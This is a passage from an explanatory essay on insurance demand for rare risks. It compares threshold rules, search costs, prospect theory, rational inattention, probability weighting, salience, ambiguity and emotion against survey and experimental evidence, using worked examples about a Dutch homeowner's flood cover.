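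Under this rule, the amount the Dutch homeowner would pay for insurance jumps at the threshold. A flood would cost her 60,000 of her 240,000 euros, leaving her with three-quarters of her wealth. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no threshold, she would pay at most 240,000 × (1 − 0.75^p) to insure against a flood with probability p. If her p\* is 1 in 500, she would pay nothing when the chance of a flood is 1 in 501, but up to about 138 euros when it is 1 in 499.

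The rule explains nothing without a separate way to measure p\*, because whenever somebody bids zero, a researcher can conclude that her threshold must have been higher than the risk. Ozdemir and Morone asked their students to state their thresholds, but the answers were too high to believe. Robinson and Botzen describe a survey in which New York City floodplain residents were told that some people find the probability of a flood too low to be concerned about, and asked whether this applied to them. Those who said yes knew less about their flood risk, gave lower estimates of the probability of a flood and the damage it would do, and worried less.

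That is roughly what the rule implies, but a "yes" answer is hard to interpret. A resident who had looked up the risk, compared it with the premium and decided against a policy could also agree that the probability was too low to be concerned about.

### When finding out costs more than it is worth

*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) explains where a threshold might come from. The people in its model maximize expected utility, but they don't know the probability of a rare event, and finding it out takes time or money. An early draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001), sets out the algebra and also assumes that people don't know the premium.

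The homeowner in the draft has three options. She can ignore insurance altogether. She can pay a search cost S to learn the probability p and the premium z for each euro of cover, and then buy as much as suits her. Or she can skip the research and commit herself to buying from the first insurer she contacts. She knows that z equals p plus some loading, and she has a rough idea, w(p, z), of how likely each combination of risk and price is. To value a search, she works out what she would do after learning each combination. If her wealth is W and she buys the best amount of cover, I, she ends a year without a flood with N = W − S − zI euros. A flood costs her L but brings in I from the insurer, which leaves her with F = N − L + I. Her expected utility from searching is

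Σ w(p, z) × [(1 − p) × U(N) + p × U(F)],

where U is utility. She searches only if this beats both of the other options.

To make the model easier to follow, suppose the price is fair. Suppose too that buyers must first spend some time finding an insurer and reading the terms. The homeowner's yearly gain from insurance is then the most she would pay for it minus the fair premium.

| Yearly chance of a flood | Fair premium, in euros | Most she would pay, in euros | Yearly gain, in euros |
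|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 6.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 69 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 689 | 89 |

If her inquiries cost 25 euros, mostly in lost time, they are worth making for a single year's cover only when the chance of a flood is above about 1 in 360. Although she has 60,000 euros at risk, her gain from insuring is only 9 euros, because she pays 60 euros for a policy worth 69. That is less than the inquiries cost.

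The cut-off is much lower if she looks further ahead. What she learns this year will probably still be true next year, and spreading the 25 euros over ten years reduces it to 2.50 a year. She should then inquire about any risk above roughly 1 in 3,600, or 1 in 2,900 if she discounts future gains by 5% a year. Ignoring a 1 in 1,000 risk for ten years would be justified only if the inquiry cost at least about 90 euros, and ignoring a 1 in 100 risk only if it cost nearly 900.

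A loading, the insurer's markup over expected claims, raises the cut-off again. If the loading is 20%, she buys only partial cover, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 she gains about 1.30 euros a year instead of 9. A 25-euro inquiry is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 1 in 46 when she counts one year of gains, or 1 in 500 when she counts ten.

Suspicion of insurers has a similar effect. Kunreuther and Pauly think many people expect to be the unlucky customer who gets a bad deal, and that an agent who works hard to sell a policy may confirm their fears, since somebody has to pay for that effort. Suppose the homeowner thinks the premium is equally likely to be fair or four times the fair rate. She would refuse the expensive policy, so her inquiries would be wasted half the time, and the one-year cut-off doubles to about 1 in 180. There is some evidence of this pessimism in health insurance.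 Research from California found that uninsured people who could afford cover had rarely shopped around and tended to overestimate premiums.

However, people who admit that they don't know their risk can have more reason to investigate it than people who are sure it is tiny. Suppose an all-or-nothing policy costs 72 euros for every house. If a homeowner is certain that her risk is 1 in 1,000, the policy is worth 69 euros to her and she has no reason to look into it. If she thinks her risk is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 500, the average is the same, but finding out that it is 1 in 500 would let her buy a policy worth 138 euros to her for 72. She has a one in two chance of that 66-euro gain, so the information is worth 33 euros to her, which is more than it costs.

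The model also implies that people should sometimes buy insurance without knowing the risk. If insurers compete and their loadings are modest, a premium of 72 euros is good evidence that the expected loss is about 60 euros. A risk-averse person who trusted the market could buy at the going price without estimating the probabilities. Kunreuther and Pauly concede that most people don't behave this way with rare disasters, and they look for reasons outside the model.

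One reason is that people show little interest in probabilities. In a study of managerial decisions, only 22% of participants asked for them. Another is that very small numbers mean little to most people. Participants in a different study judged a chemical plant about equally safe whether the stated probability was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Someone who can't tell those probabilities apart would gain nothing by finding out which was true. In these explanations, though, people are no longer calculating what information is worth.

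### Dropping the risk before weighing it

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1979 that people may discard a small risk when they simplify a choice, before they evaluate it. This editing is the first stage of their prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility. The online economics handbook EconPort gives the example of a 49% chance of winning 51, which people are likely to treat as an even chance of winning 50. They are also likely to discard extremely unlikely outcomes. If the homeowner discards the flood, she sees only a choice between paying a premium and keeping her money, so she won't buy insurance at any price.

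This resembles the threshold rule but differs in two ways. First, how people edit depends on which options they see and how those options are presented, so the same person might drop a 1 in 1,000 flood when it is listed beside several likelier losses and keep it when it stands alone. Second, Kahneman and Tversky thought that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight, so a homeowner who doesn't drop the flood may well overpay to insure against it. Two people with similar attitudes to risk could therefore end up at opposite extremes if only one of them rounds the probability to zero.

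Kahneman and Tversky's explanation fits the two groups in the auctions better than any other explanation in this section. But it would also fit almost any other division, because they gave no rule for predicting who will ignore a given risk and who will exaggerate it.

Prospect theory can also lead people to buy no insurance against a risk they are aware of. Kunreuther, Sanderson and Vetschera show in *Prospect Theory and Insurance Behavior* that the best decision for any given risk is either full cover or none. In this theory, each further euro lost hurts less than the one before. A small amount of cover is therefore a poor purchase, because the first euros of premium hurt the most, while the cover only reduces the far end of a huge loss, where a euro more or less hardly matters. As the buyer adds cover, each further euro of premium hurts less and each further euro of protection relieves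 more, so if any cover is worth buying, full cover is best.

If the homeowner maximized expected utility, she would instead insure a third of her loss at a 20% loading. But the all-or-nothing result concerns how much cover people buy at a given price, rather than how much they would pay for a full policy. Someone who buys nothing at 60 euros might buy full cover at 20, so the result does not explain bids of zero.

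### Attention goes to likelier events

When the 2011 earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the staff had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion. Their emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. The economists Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt, who tell this story in *Inattention to Rare Events* (2014), argue that capable people can end up without such instructions because they have allocated their attention rationally.

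A person in their model has to plan what she will do in normal times and in a rare event before she knows which is coming. She knows both probabilities, but she can process only a limited amount of information, κ, which the researchers count in bits. Each bit of attention that she gives to one of the two situations cuts the average cost of her mistakes there to a quarter. Call the average cost of acting with no preparation c_r in the rare event and c_n in normal times. In the simplest version, she divides κ into κ_r and κ_n to minimize

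p_r × c_r × 4^(−κ_r) + p_n × c_n × 4^(−κ_n).

In the solution, she gives the rare event no thought if (p_r × c_r) / (p_n × c_n) is at most 4^(−κ).

Suppose the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, and being unprepared for one costs ten times as much as being unprepared for an ordinary year. Weighted by probability, the cost of being unprepared for a flood is then about 1/100 of the cost for an ordinary year. A homeowner with three bits of attention ignores the flood because this ratio is below her cut-off of 1/64. With four bits, her cut-off falls to 1/256, so she gives about a third of a bit to the flood and the rest to everything else.

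Even then she is badly prepared. If she divides her attention in the best way, the probability of each situation multiplied by the loss from her mistakes in it will be equal. Her mistakes in a 1 in 1,000 event will therefore be about a thousand times as harmful as her mistakes in a normal year, so good decisions in ordinary years are no evidence that someone is ready for a disaster.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) call such people "consciously unprepared" in the published version, *Lack of preparation for rare events*. The homeowner believes the flood is possible, and she should still be willing to pay 69 euros for a finished policy if somebody offered her one. Their model is about planning rather than insurance, so it explains why she has no policy only to the extent that choosing one takes thought.

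Two other reasons for neglecting a risk have nothing to do with its size. One is a limit on how much a person can lose, as when a house is worth less than its mortgage and the owner can walk away. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that such a limit can reduce attention to a rare event even if the same limit applies in normal times, because people make their worst mistakes in rare events, which is when the limit matters most. The other reason is the behavior of other people. If a person benefits from doing what everyone else does, she has less reason to prepare when others don't. A homeowner might reason, for instance, that the government is more likely to rescue a whole street of uninsured families than a single one.

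### Where do people's thresholds lie?

Robinson and Botzen came closest to measuring thresholds directly. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine owning a 240,000-euro house and told them the government would pay nothing toward uninsured damage, which removed disaster aid as a reason to refuse insurance. Flood insurance was not on sale in the Netherlands, so nobody could copy the price of a policy they already had. The homeowners stated the most they would pay to insure against a 60,000-euro flood loss at nine probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 95%.

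| Lowest probability at which they would pay | Homeowners | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 783 | 75.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 131 | 12.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 3.6% |
| 5% | 18 | 1.7% |
| 25% or more | 13 | 1.2% |
| None of the nine | 59 | 5.7% |

The 783 people who paid even when the risk was 1 in 10,000 must have a lower threshold than that, if they have one at all. The other quarter of the sample paid nothing at that risk. Of these, 199 people, or 19% of the sample, behaved as the rule predicts and paid once the risk was high enough. The other 59 never paid, so they provide little evidence about thresholds.

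Some of the 199 may not have had a threshold either. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the policy was worth 6.90 euros, and the smallest amount on the list was 1 euro. A homeowner who valued cover at a tenth of its worth, or 0.69 euros, would have had to overstate its value or decline. Her first positive bid would distinguish her from somebody with a threshold. If that bid came at 1 in 1,000, it would be about 7 euros for her, and 69 or more for somebody who had suddenly begun to take the risk seriously. Robinson and Botzen's analysis of thresholds records only whether each bid was zero, so it can't distinguish between them.

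The order of the questions may also have created thresholds that people don't normally have. Everybody saw the risks from smallest to largest, so a respondent who guessed that the risks would keep rising might have felt she should start insuring somewhere in the middle.

The answers were not very consistent either. Of the 982 people, 46% bid less against a likelier flood at least once, and some of these reversals involved zeros. By the time the risk reached 1 in 100, only 90 people had never offered to pay, but about 10% of the sample, or more than 100 people, refused to pay at that level. At least nine people must therefore have offered to pay at a lower probability and later refused, which a fixed threshold cannot explain. Robinson and Botzen suspect that people answering online with nobody watching were less motivated than they would have been in a laboratory.

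They also tested whether emotions predict the threshold, measured as the number of probabilities a person refused before first paying. People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they were worried about flooding at their current home, and that they would regret having no insurance if a flood came. Each extra point of worry went with about 0.10 fewer refusals, and each extra point of regret with about 0.08 fewer. The most worried people therefore made about 0.4 fewer refusals than the least worried, a difference slightly larger than the average number of refusals, which was only a third. But worry and regret together accounted for just over 2% of the variation in the threshold. Among the 526 people who never contradicted themselves, the effects were somewhat larger and accounted for about 4%.

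It is unclear whether people's feelings influenced their insurance decisions or the decisions influenced the feelings they reported, because the questions about feelings came second. A person who had just refused cover several times might have been reluctant to say that she would regret refusing. The worry question was also about people's real homes, and almost a fifth of the sample lived where no river could flood them.

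Education and income had no detectable connection with the threshold. This counts against the idea that zero bids come mainly from people who don't understand probabilities, although better-educated homeowners did make higher maximum bids. A person's highest bid was also unrelated to her threshold. Robinson and Botzen conclude that different things determine whether people pay and how much. But the highest of a person's nine bids will usually be for insurance against a very likely flood, so it is weak evidence of what she would pay to insure against a rare one.

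### Telling the explanations apart

All of these accounts can produce an uninsured homeowner facing a small risk. They differ in what would change her mind.

| Why she has no insurance | If somebody tells her the odds and the price | If the possible loss doubles | If the rest of her life gets busier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is below her threshold | She buys only if the odds turn out to be above p\* | No change | No change |
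| Finding out costs too much | She buys if the price is good | She may start to inquire | She inquires less if her time has become more valuable |
| She edits the risk out | No change unless the new description keeps the risk in view | No change | No change |
| Likelier events take her attention | Little change, since she knew the odds already | She gives the risk more thought | She gives the risk less thought |

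The first column is the easiest to check, because most experimenters tell people the odds and ask for a bid on the spot. That leaves nothing to search for, so if search costs were the full explanation, nobody would bid zero. Yet many people did in McClelland's auctions and in the experiment by Schade and colleagues. Kunreuther and Pauly allow for an "implicit" cost, which could include the effort of thinking. That is a fairly good explanation for the Dutch homeowners who bid nothing at 1 in 10,000, where a fair policy would have gained them only 90 cents. It doesn't explain well why people bid zero round after round in an auction, since they had already made the effort to turn up and had little else to think about.

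A second test is whether the cut-off depends on the size of the loss. If the homeowner's flood would cost her 120,000 euros instead of 60,000, the one-year cut-off for a 25-euro inquiry falls from 1 in 360 to about 1 in 1,850, because the larger loss would hurt her so much more, whereas a fixed p\* stays the same. In the urn game, the rarest losses were also the largest, and people were least willing to insure against them, as we would expect if they looked only at the probability. Theil's students and the people who had earned money in a quiz showed the opposite pattern. Schade and colleagues still recorded many zero bids with large sums at stake, so evidently not everyone will pay to insure against a larger loss.

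Loubergé and Outreville's questionnaires give some support to the editing account. The preference for insuring rare losses vanished when students saw all the questions together, which none of the other accounts obviously explains. But students who knew some economics of risk kept the preference, and Theil doubted that grouping the questions mattered.

Outside the laboratory, ignorance seems to matter more. Only about 10% of the Dutch homeowners refused to pay anything when they knew that the chance of a flood was 1 in 100, and more than half of those also refused at every other probability. In the American flood zones that Wagner studied, where the official risk was at least 1 in 100, over 40% of homeowners had no policy. The comparison is loose, since the Dutch could name any price and the Americans had to accept or refuse the one offered. Still, that price was only about two-thirds of the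 expected payout. Many of the Americans probably did not know their odds of a flood or what a policy cost, as was true of half the uninsured homeowners in flood areas in 1974.

Search costs alone can't account for this. At two-thirds of the fair premium and a 1 in 100 risk, insuring the 60,000-euro loss would be worth about 289 euros to our homeowner in the first year, far more than enough to justify a few phone calls. To skip those calls, she would already have to believe that no flood could reach her or that the policy was bound to be a bad deal. The effort of inquiring then explains why she never discovers her mistake, but we still have to explain how she came to make it.

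On most of these accounts, selling several kinds of cover in one policy should raise demand. Three unrelated dangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 60,000 euros of damage, together pose a risk of about 3 in 1,000, which is above a threshold of 1 in 500. A fair policy covering all three is worth 27 euros a year more than it costs, just enough to justify a 25-euro inquiry. The evidence is mixed. Robinson and Botzen report that bundling raised demand in the 1977 research by Slovic and colleagues but lowered it in an experiment two years later. In the 1930s, American insurers began to sell cover for tornadoes, explosions, riots and hail as a single addition to fire insurance, but few people bought it, and some thought it a luxury.

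## Why do those who take a small risk seriously pay so much?

A homeowner who ignores a small risk will bid nothing for insurance, but other people bid several times the expected loss. The most common explanation for the high bids is probability weighting, which means giving small probabilities too much influence. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) thought it could help explain why people like both insurance and gambling, since insurance policies and lottery tickets both pay out on unlikely events.

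### A curve that exaggerates small probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later gave this idea a formula. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money, with 28 gambles involving gains and 28 involving losses. Each student received $25 for taking part, whatever they chose. From their choices, the researchers estimated the weight, w(p), that they gave to a loss with probability p:

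w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If δ is somewhat less than 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The median δ for losses was 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.01 a weight of about 0.04.

A second formula gives the value of losing x dollars as −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

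Suppose someone with these median values faces a 1% chance of losing $40, as in McClelland's auctions. The most she would pay for insurance is the premium P that hurts as much as the weighted loss:

2.25 × P^0.88 = 0.0397 × 2.25 × 40^0.88.

The most she would pay, P, is about $1.02, or 2.6 times the expected loss of 40 cents. The most common bid in the auctions was $1.00. The 2.25 multiplier on losses cancels out because the premium and the damage are both losses. If she thought of the premium as an ordinary expense instead, the multiplier would apply only to the damage, and she would pay up to $2.57. The theory can therefore fit some larger bids, but only because it doesn't specify what people regard as a loss.

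The same formulas predict that the Dutch homeowner would pay about 263 euros to insure against her 60,000-euro flood at a risk of 1 in 1,000, compared with 69 euros under Bernoulli's theory. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, she would pay about 44 euros for a policy with a fair premium of 6 euros.

These figures extend the curve beyond the evidence for it. Tversky and Kahneman say it fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Only two of their loss gambles had a 1% chance of losing. The median student would have paid $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, and $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. The curve implies about $5 and $10, so its close match with the auction bids is partly luck.

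A smooth curve also doesn't explain why some people bid nothing. It gives every probability above zero some weight, so everyone with a δ of 0.69 should overpay for insurance against a rare loss. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the curve is unreliable for very small probabilities.

One remedy is to combine the curve with a threshold of concern. If the homeowner ignores risks below 1 in 500 and applies the curve to the rest, her bid jumps from zero to about 450 euros as the risk passes her threshold. If she used Bernoulli's utility instead of the curve, it would jump to only 138 euros. The gap between the two groups comes from the threshold, but weighting makes it wider.

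Another remedy is to let people have different curves. Someone with a δ of 1.3 gives small probabilities too little weight, and would pay only about 4 cents to insure against the 1% chance of losing $40. She might well round that down to zero. Even Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students showed signs of such differences. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, most usually preferred to pay a sure sum, but three usually preferred to gamble.

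Neither remedy explains the bids in Jena, where students with 500 units bid an average of 179 to insure them all against a 1% risk. The curve implies a bid of about 13. To bid 179, a student would have to give a 1% probability a weight of about 0.40. The curve also implies that halving the probability would reduce the bid by about two-fifths, but these students bid slightly more when it was halved.

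### Starting from the size of the loss

Those bids make more sense if people start with the amount they could lose and adjust downward for its probability, but stop too soon. A bidder in McClelland's auctions would start at $40 and move toward the expected loss of 40 cents. If she went 98.5% of the way, she would stop at 99 cents. The students in Jena went only about 65% of the way from 500 units to the expected loss of 5. Halving the probability would hardly have affected where they stopped, because it would only have lowered the expected loss from 5 to 2.5.

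This kind of adjustment leads to large errors when a loss is unlikely and almost none when it is likely, because the expected value of a likely loss is closer to the starting point. The table compares this adjustment with probability weighting for a $40 loss, assuming that people always adjust 98.5% of the way to the expected value.

| Chance of losing $40 | Expected loss | Bid with probability weighting | Bid with too little adjustment |
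|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.04 | $0.18 | $0.64 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.40 | $1.02 | $0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | $4.00 | $5.35 | $4.54 |
| 4 in 10 | $16.00 | $13.79 | $16.36 |
| 9 in 10 | $36.00 | $29.94 | $36.06 |

Average bids in the auctions were close to the expected loss except when the risk was 1 in 100. This pattern fits the last column somewhat better. The two explanations differ most at a risk of 1 in 1,000, which McClelland and colleagues did not test.

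However, the adjustment account doesn't predict how far people will adjust, because the figures of 98.5% and 65% come from the bids they are supposed to explain. The starting point is also a guess. In Jena, the random price could be as high as a student's entire earnings, so students may have started from the highest possible price rather than the possible loss. Someone who started from the most likely outcome, losing nothing, and never adjusted would bid zero. Two starting points could produce two groups of bidders, but we can't tell from the bids alone where anyone started.

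Salience theory, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published in 2012, also gives the size of the loss a role. In this theory, people compare their options outcome by outcome and give extra weight to the outcome where the contrast is greatest. One measure of the contrast between two sums x and y is

|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number.

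Say a bidder can insure against the $40 loss for 50 cents. She compares losing 50 cents with losing $40 if the red chip comes out, and with losing nothing if a white chip does. With θ at 0.1, the contrast is 0.97 for the red chip and 0.83 for the white one, so she focuses on the red chip. If she then gives the white chip only 70% of its proper weight, she acts as if the chance of a loss were 1.4%, and the policy is worth 57 cents to her. She would pay a dollar only if she cut the white chip's weight to about 39% of its proper value.

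The price of the policy can reverse the effect. At $2, paying for insurance that turns out not to be needed becomes the more striking outcome, so the bidder gives the red chip too little weight. The same 1% risk can seem larger or smaller than it is, depending on what insurance costs, whereas on Tversky and Kahneman's curve its weight is always 0.04. Salience might explain why some people dismiss an expensive policy, but it doesn't explain bids of zero either, because the policy would still be worth about 28 cents to them.

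### When the odds are vague

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the exact probability of a disaster, and they may pay extra for insurance because of that ambiguity. *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2021) measured this extra amount in a survey of more than 4,000 Americans. Each respondent imagined owning a machine that would pay 100 virtual dollars, worth $5 in real money, unless it broke down. The survey used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to find the most each respondent would pay to insure the machine, and the researchers paid out on some of the respondents' decisions.

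Respondents knew the exact chance of a breakdown in five of the ten decisions and only a range, such as 3% to 7%, in the other five. The researchers told half of the respondents that every number in the range was equally likely and told the other half nothing more. They defined the uncertainty premium as what a person would pay when given the range minus what she would pay when told the chance was exactly its midpoint.

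Someone who follows expected utility theory and considers every number in the range equally likely should pay no uncertainty premium, because for a single machine, a risk somewhere between 3% and 7% is no worse to them than a risk of exactly 5%. But the average premium was as high as 100% of the fair price when the probability was low. On a 5% risk, that would be 5 virtual dollars, or 25 real cents. The premium was about the same whether or not people knew that all the numbers were equally likely.

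People paid the uncertainty premium on top of a markup for known risks, which was also largest at low probabilities. When the chance of loss was above about 60%, people on average paid less than the expected loss. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that probability weighting is needed to explain this reversal, and that people differ widely in how they weight known probabilities. People with more financial knowledge and higher cognitive ability distorted these probabilities less.

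Those who paid the highest markups for known risks tended to pay the lowest uncertainty premiums, with a correlation between −0.24 and −0.35 at every probability. Ambiguity may therefore narrow the gap between low and high bidders by raising the low bids more. This fits the experiment by Schade and colleagues, in which fewer people bid zero when the probability was vague. But the lowest probability in the survey was 2%, and the random price ranged up to the full value of the machine, which may have inflated the bids.

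Earlier experiments disagree about how much ambiguity matters. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (2001), in *The Valuation of Insurance under Uncertainty*, held auctions for insurance and found that vague probabilities affected bids only weakly, and less than in experiments by Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther that gave people less reason to answer truthfully. Other researchers found no significant effect. Di Mauro and Maffioletti expected people to be calmer when told more about how the probability was determined, but the information slightly raised what they would pay.

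To explain these premiums, Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth proposed that people start with a best guess of the probability and then imagine other values it might have. People adjust a guess of 1% upward, because there is far more room above it than below, and a guess of 90% downward. The model predicts that people will pay extra for insurance against vague risks when the probability is low and less when it is high.

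Ambiguity could help explain why people pay high prices for terrorism insurance, since nobody knows the probability of an attack. But it doesn't explain the dollar bids in McClelland's auctions well, because participants knew the odds, even if recent draws swayed them.

### Does fear make people ignore probability?

Tversky and Kahneman's curve applies equally to every kind of loss. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that its shape depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses. When the emotion is strong, the mere possibility of the outcome has a large effect on people, and further changes in its probability have little.

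In one of their studies, people imagined facing an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance, according to Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance. Tversky and Kahneman's curve implies about 37 times as much for either threat, so people were less sensitive to probability than the curve predicts even when only money was at stake.

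In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the study as part of a broader argument that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They then take costly precautions and demand laws against tiny risks. He doesn't claim that people usually ignore probability, and he expects them to consider it more when they can see what their precautions cost. He also notes that people who neglect probability may treat a substantial risk as if it did not exist. His idea is therefore compatible with both groups of bidders, but it is harder to test because he doesn't specify who will panic and who will ignore the risk.

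The answers about electric shocks may be rational. Someone who pays to leave the experiment avoids the wait as well as the shock, and waiting may be unpleasant even when the chance of a shock is 1%. If avoiding the wait is worth $6.97 to her and avoiding the shock itself is worth $3.06, she should pay $7 when the chance is 1% and $10 when it is 99%. Similarly, a homeowner who pays 300 euros for flood cover may be buying a year without worry as well as financial protection. In the experiment by Schade and colleagues, people's bids were more closely related to their worry than to their estimates of the probability.

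The study has other weaknesses. The shocks were imaginary, and separate groups considered the 1% and 99% chances. Few people know what avoiding a shock is worth to them, so both groups may simply have named a modest sum. People can judge a $20 penalty more easily because it is already in dollars.

Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 people real shocks to the foot. They first experienced shocks of various strengths and probabilities, then made 60 choices between a weaker, more likely shock and a stronger, less likely one. The researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to each person's choices. The median δ was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 for losses of money. If fear had made people less sensitive to probability, δ should have been lower.

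This result counts against a special curve for frightening outcomes, but only for moderate probabilities. The smallest chance of a shock was 1 in 6, which the curve weights at about 0.23. Participants had also felt many shocks before they made their choices, and may have dreaded them less than people who could only imagine them. The estimates for 46% of participants fitted the 0.69 from the money gambles but not expected utility theory, while those for 14% fitted expected utility theory but not the 0.69.

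In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's studies, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When they had a 1% chance of receiving their choice, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when they were certain to receive it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, and 47% chose the kiss at 1% and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. This failed replication casts doubt on the general theory, but it doesn't directly test the answers about shocks.

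In their own survey, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. The cancer risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Some students read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Cancer risk | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
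| 1 in a million | $59 | $211 |

People given the plain description would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, while the size of the risk hardly mattered to those given the vivid description. But three of the four averages are similar, so this contrast depends on one group of 19 people, whose offers averaged $59. The larger effect in the table is that almost everyone offered a lot. Someone who would pay $211 to remove a 1 in a million risk of death values her life at $211 million, if she would pay at the same rate to remove larger risks.

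Affection may also raise demand for insurance. In *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions*, Hsee and Kunreuther (2000) found that people were more willing to insure an object if they loved it, even though the policy would pay the same amount. Standard theory doesn't predict this, because $100 buys the same things whether or not the owner loved the painting they lost. They suggest that people see the payment as consolation. This could lead someone to overpay without misjudging the probability.

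The four original studies that Yan Yi Law and Gilad Feldman planned to repeat were small, with 316 participants in total. Their replication would use a much larger sample. A peer-review service accepted their plan in June 2023, before they had collected any data (Chambers, 2023, *Understanding how object-oriented emotional attachment influences economic response to loss*). One reviewer worried that telling participants they loved an object might show them which answer the researchers expected. Law and Feldman committed to calling the replication successful only if at least three of the four studies found an effect in the same direction as the original (*Reply to PCIRR decision letter #395*, 2023). They don't seem to have published the results.

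Other research suggests that the effect depends on the type of emotion. *The Influence of Affect on Heuristic Thinking in Insurance Demand* (2020) describes an experiment with 272 people in which feelings about the decision itself, as well as good moods, made people rely more on a mental shortcut, but bad moods with an unrelated cause had no effect. General anxiety therefore may not lead someone to overpay for flood insurance, though anxiety about floods could.

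People can overpay without strong emotion. Many bidders in McClelland's auctions paid two and a half times the expected loss to insure against losing $40, which nobody had reason to dread the way people dread cancer.

### Do people's attitudes to risk predict what they insure?

If probability weighting makes people overpay for insurance, those who overweight small probabilities in other choices should buy more of it. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) tested this in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* with 1,730 people, some university students and others recruited online. Participants earned money by doing a task, chose between lotteries, and decided how much of a possible loss to insure in twelve situations with different probabilities and prices. Both kinds of decision involved similar sums of real money.

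The researchers used the lottery choices to measure how strongly each person weighted probabilities, how averse she was to losses and how quickly the value of extra money declined for her. A person one standard deviation above the average on any of these measures bought only about 4% more cover. The connection between probability weighting and insurance was stronger when the loss was unlikely, as the theory predicts.

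The researchers then used the lottery choices to fit seventeen models for each person, including expected utility and several versions of prospect theory, and predicted how much that person would insure. Every model was less accurate than choosing a level of cover at random. When the model that was best at ranking people within a situation predicted that one person would insure 10 percentage points more of the loss than another, the actual difference was 0.8 points on average.

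A model can do worse than random guessing if it makes extreme predictions about people who make moderate choices. Suppose someone insures half of her loss. A model that predicts either full cover or none is off by 50 percentage points, while a random guess between 0% and 100% is off by 25 on average.

The models' predictions were wrong in two main ways. First, they greatly overestimated how sensitive people were to prices, by a factor of more than six in the case of expected utility theory. Second, they predicted that people would insure at least as large a share of an unlikely loss as of a likely one. People insured a smaller share of unlikely losses, although most of them had overweighted small probabilities in the lotteries.

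That second mistake is hard to explain if probability weighting drives insurance choices. The same people who exaggerated small probabilities when choosing between lotteries bought less cover when the probability of a loss was small. This result is similar to that of the urn game, but conflicts with the experiment in which people insured money they had earned in a quiz. It doesn't directly test why bids in the auctions were high, because participants chose how much cover to buy at a given price rather than the most they would pay for full cover.

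Differences between lotteries and insurance can't fully explain the failure. Jaspersen and colleagues also fitted a model to some of each person's insurance choices and used it to predict the others. The model was reasonably good at distinguishing people who bought a lot of insurance from people who bought little, but assuming that each person would always buy her average amount gave better predictions. People seem to have fairly stable habits of insuring, which the usual theories of risk don't capture well.

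### When a gamble is hard to value

One reason these models fail may be that probability weighting partly reflects the difficulty of valuing gambles rather than a taste for or against risk. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber reported in 2023 that people who were less sure how much a gamble was worth to them reacted less to its probability. They valued unlikely outcomes too highly and likely ones too little, as though they were shifting their answers toward the middle.

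Very little hedging is enough to produce the dollar bids. Suppose a bidder is told that the probability of a loss is 1%. She gives that figure 97% of the weight and gives the other 3% to a vague sense that the loss might or might not happen, which she treats as a 50% chance. She will then act as if the probability were about 2.5% and pay 99 cents to insure against losing $40. At a stated probability of 40%, the same weighting would raise her bid by less than 1%.

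In an experiment published in 2024, Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries and "mirrors", which carried no risk. A lottery might offer a 10% chance of $25. Its mirror was a set of 100 boxes, ten of which held $25, and it always paid the average of all the boxes, $2.50. Nobody should pay more than $2.50 for that mirror, however they feel about risk. Yet people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries, paying too much when few boxes held money and too little when most did.

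Uri Simonsohn and other critics replied that many participants had misunderstood the instructions. Those who answered the comprehension questions correctly valued the mirrors much more accurately but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. If the critics are right, difficulty explains only part of probability weighting, and people also respond to the risk itself.

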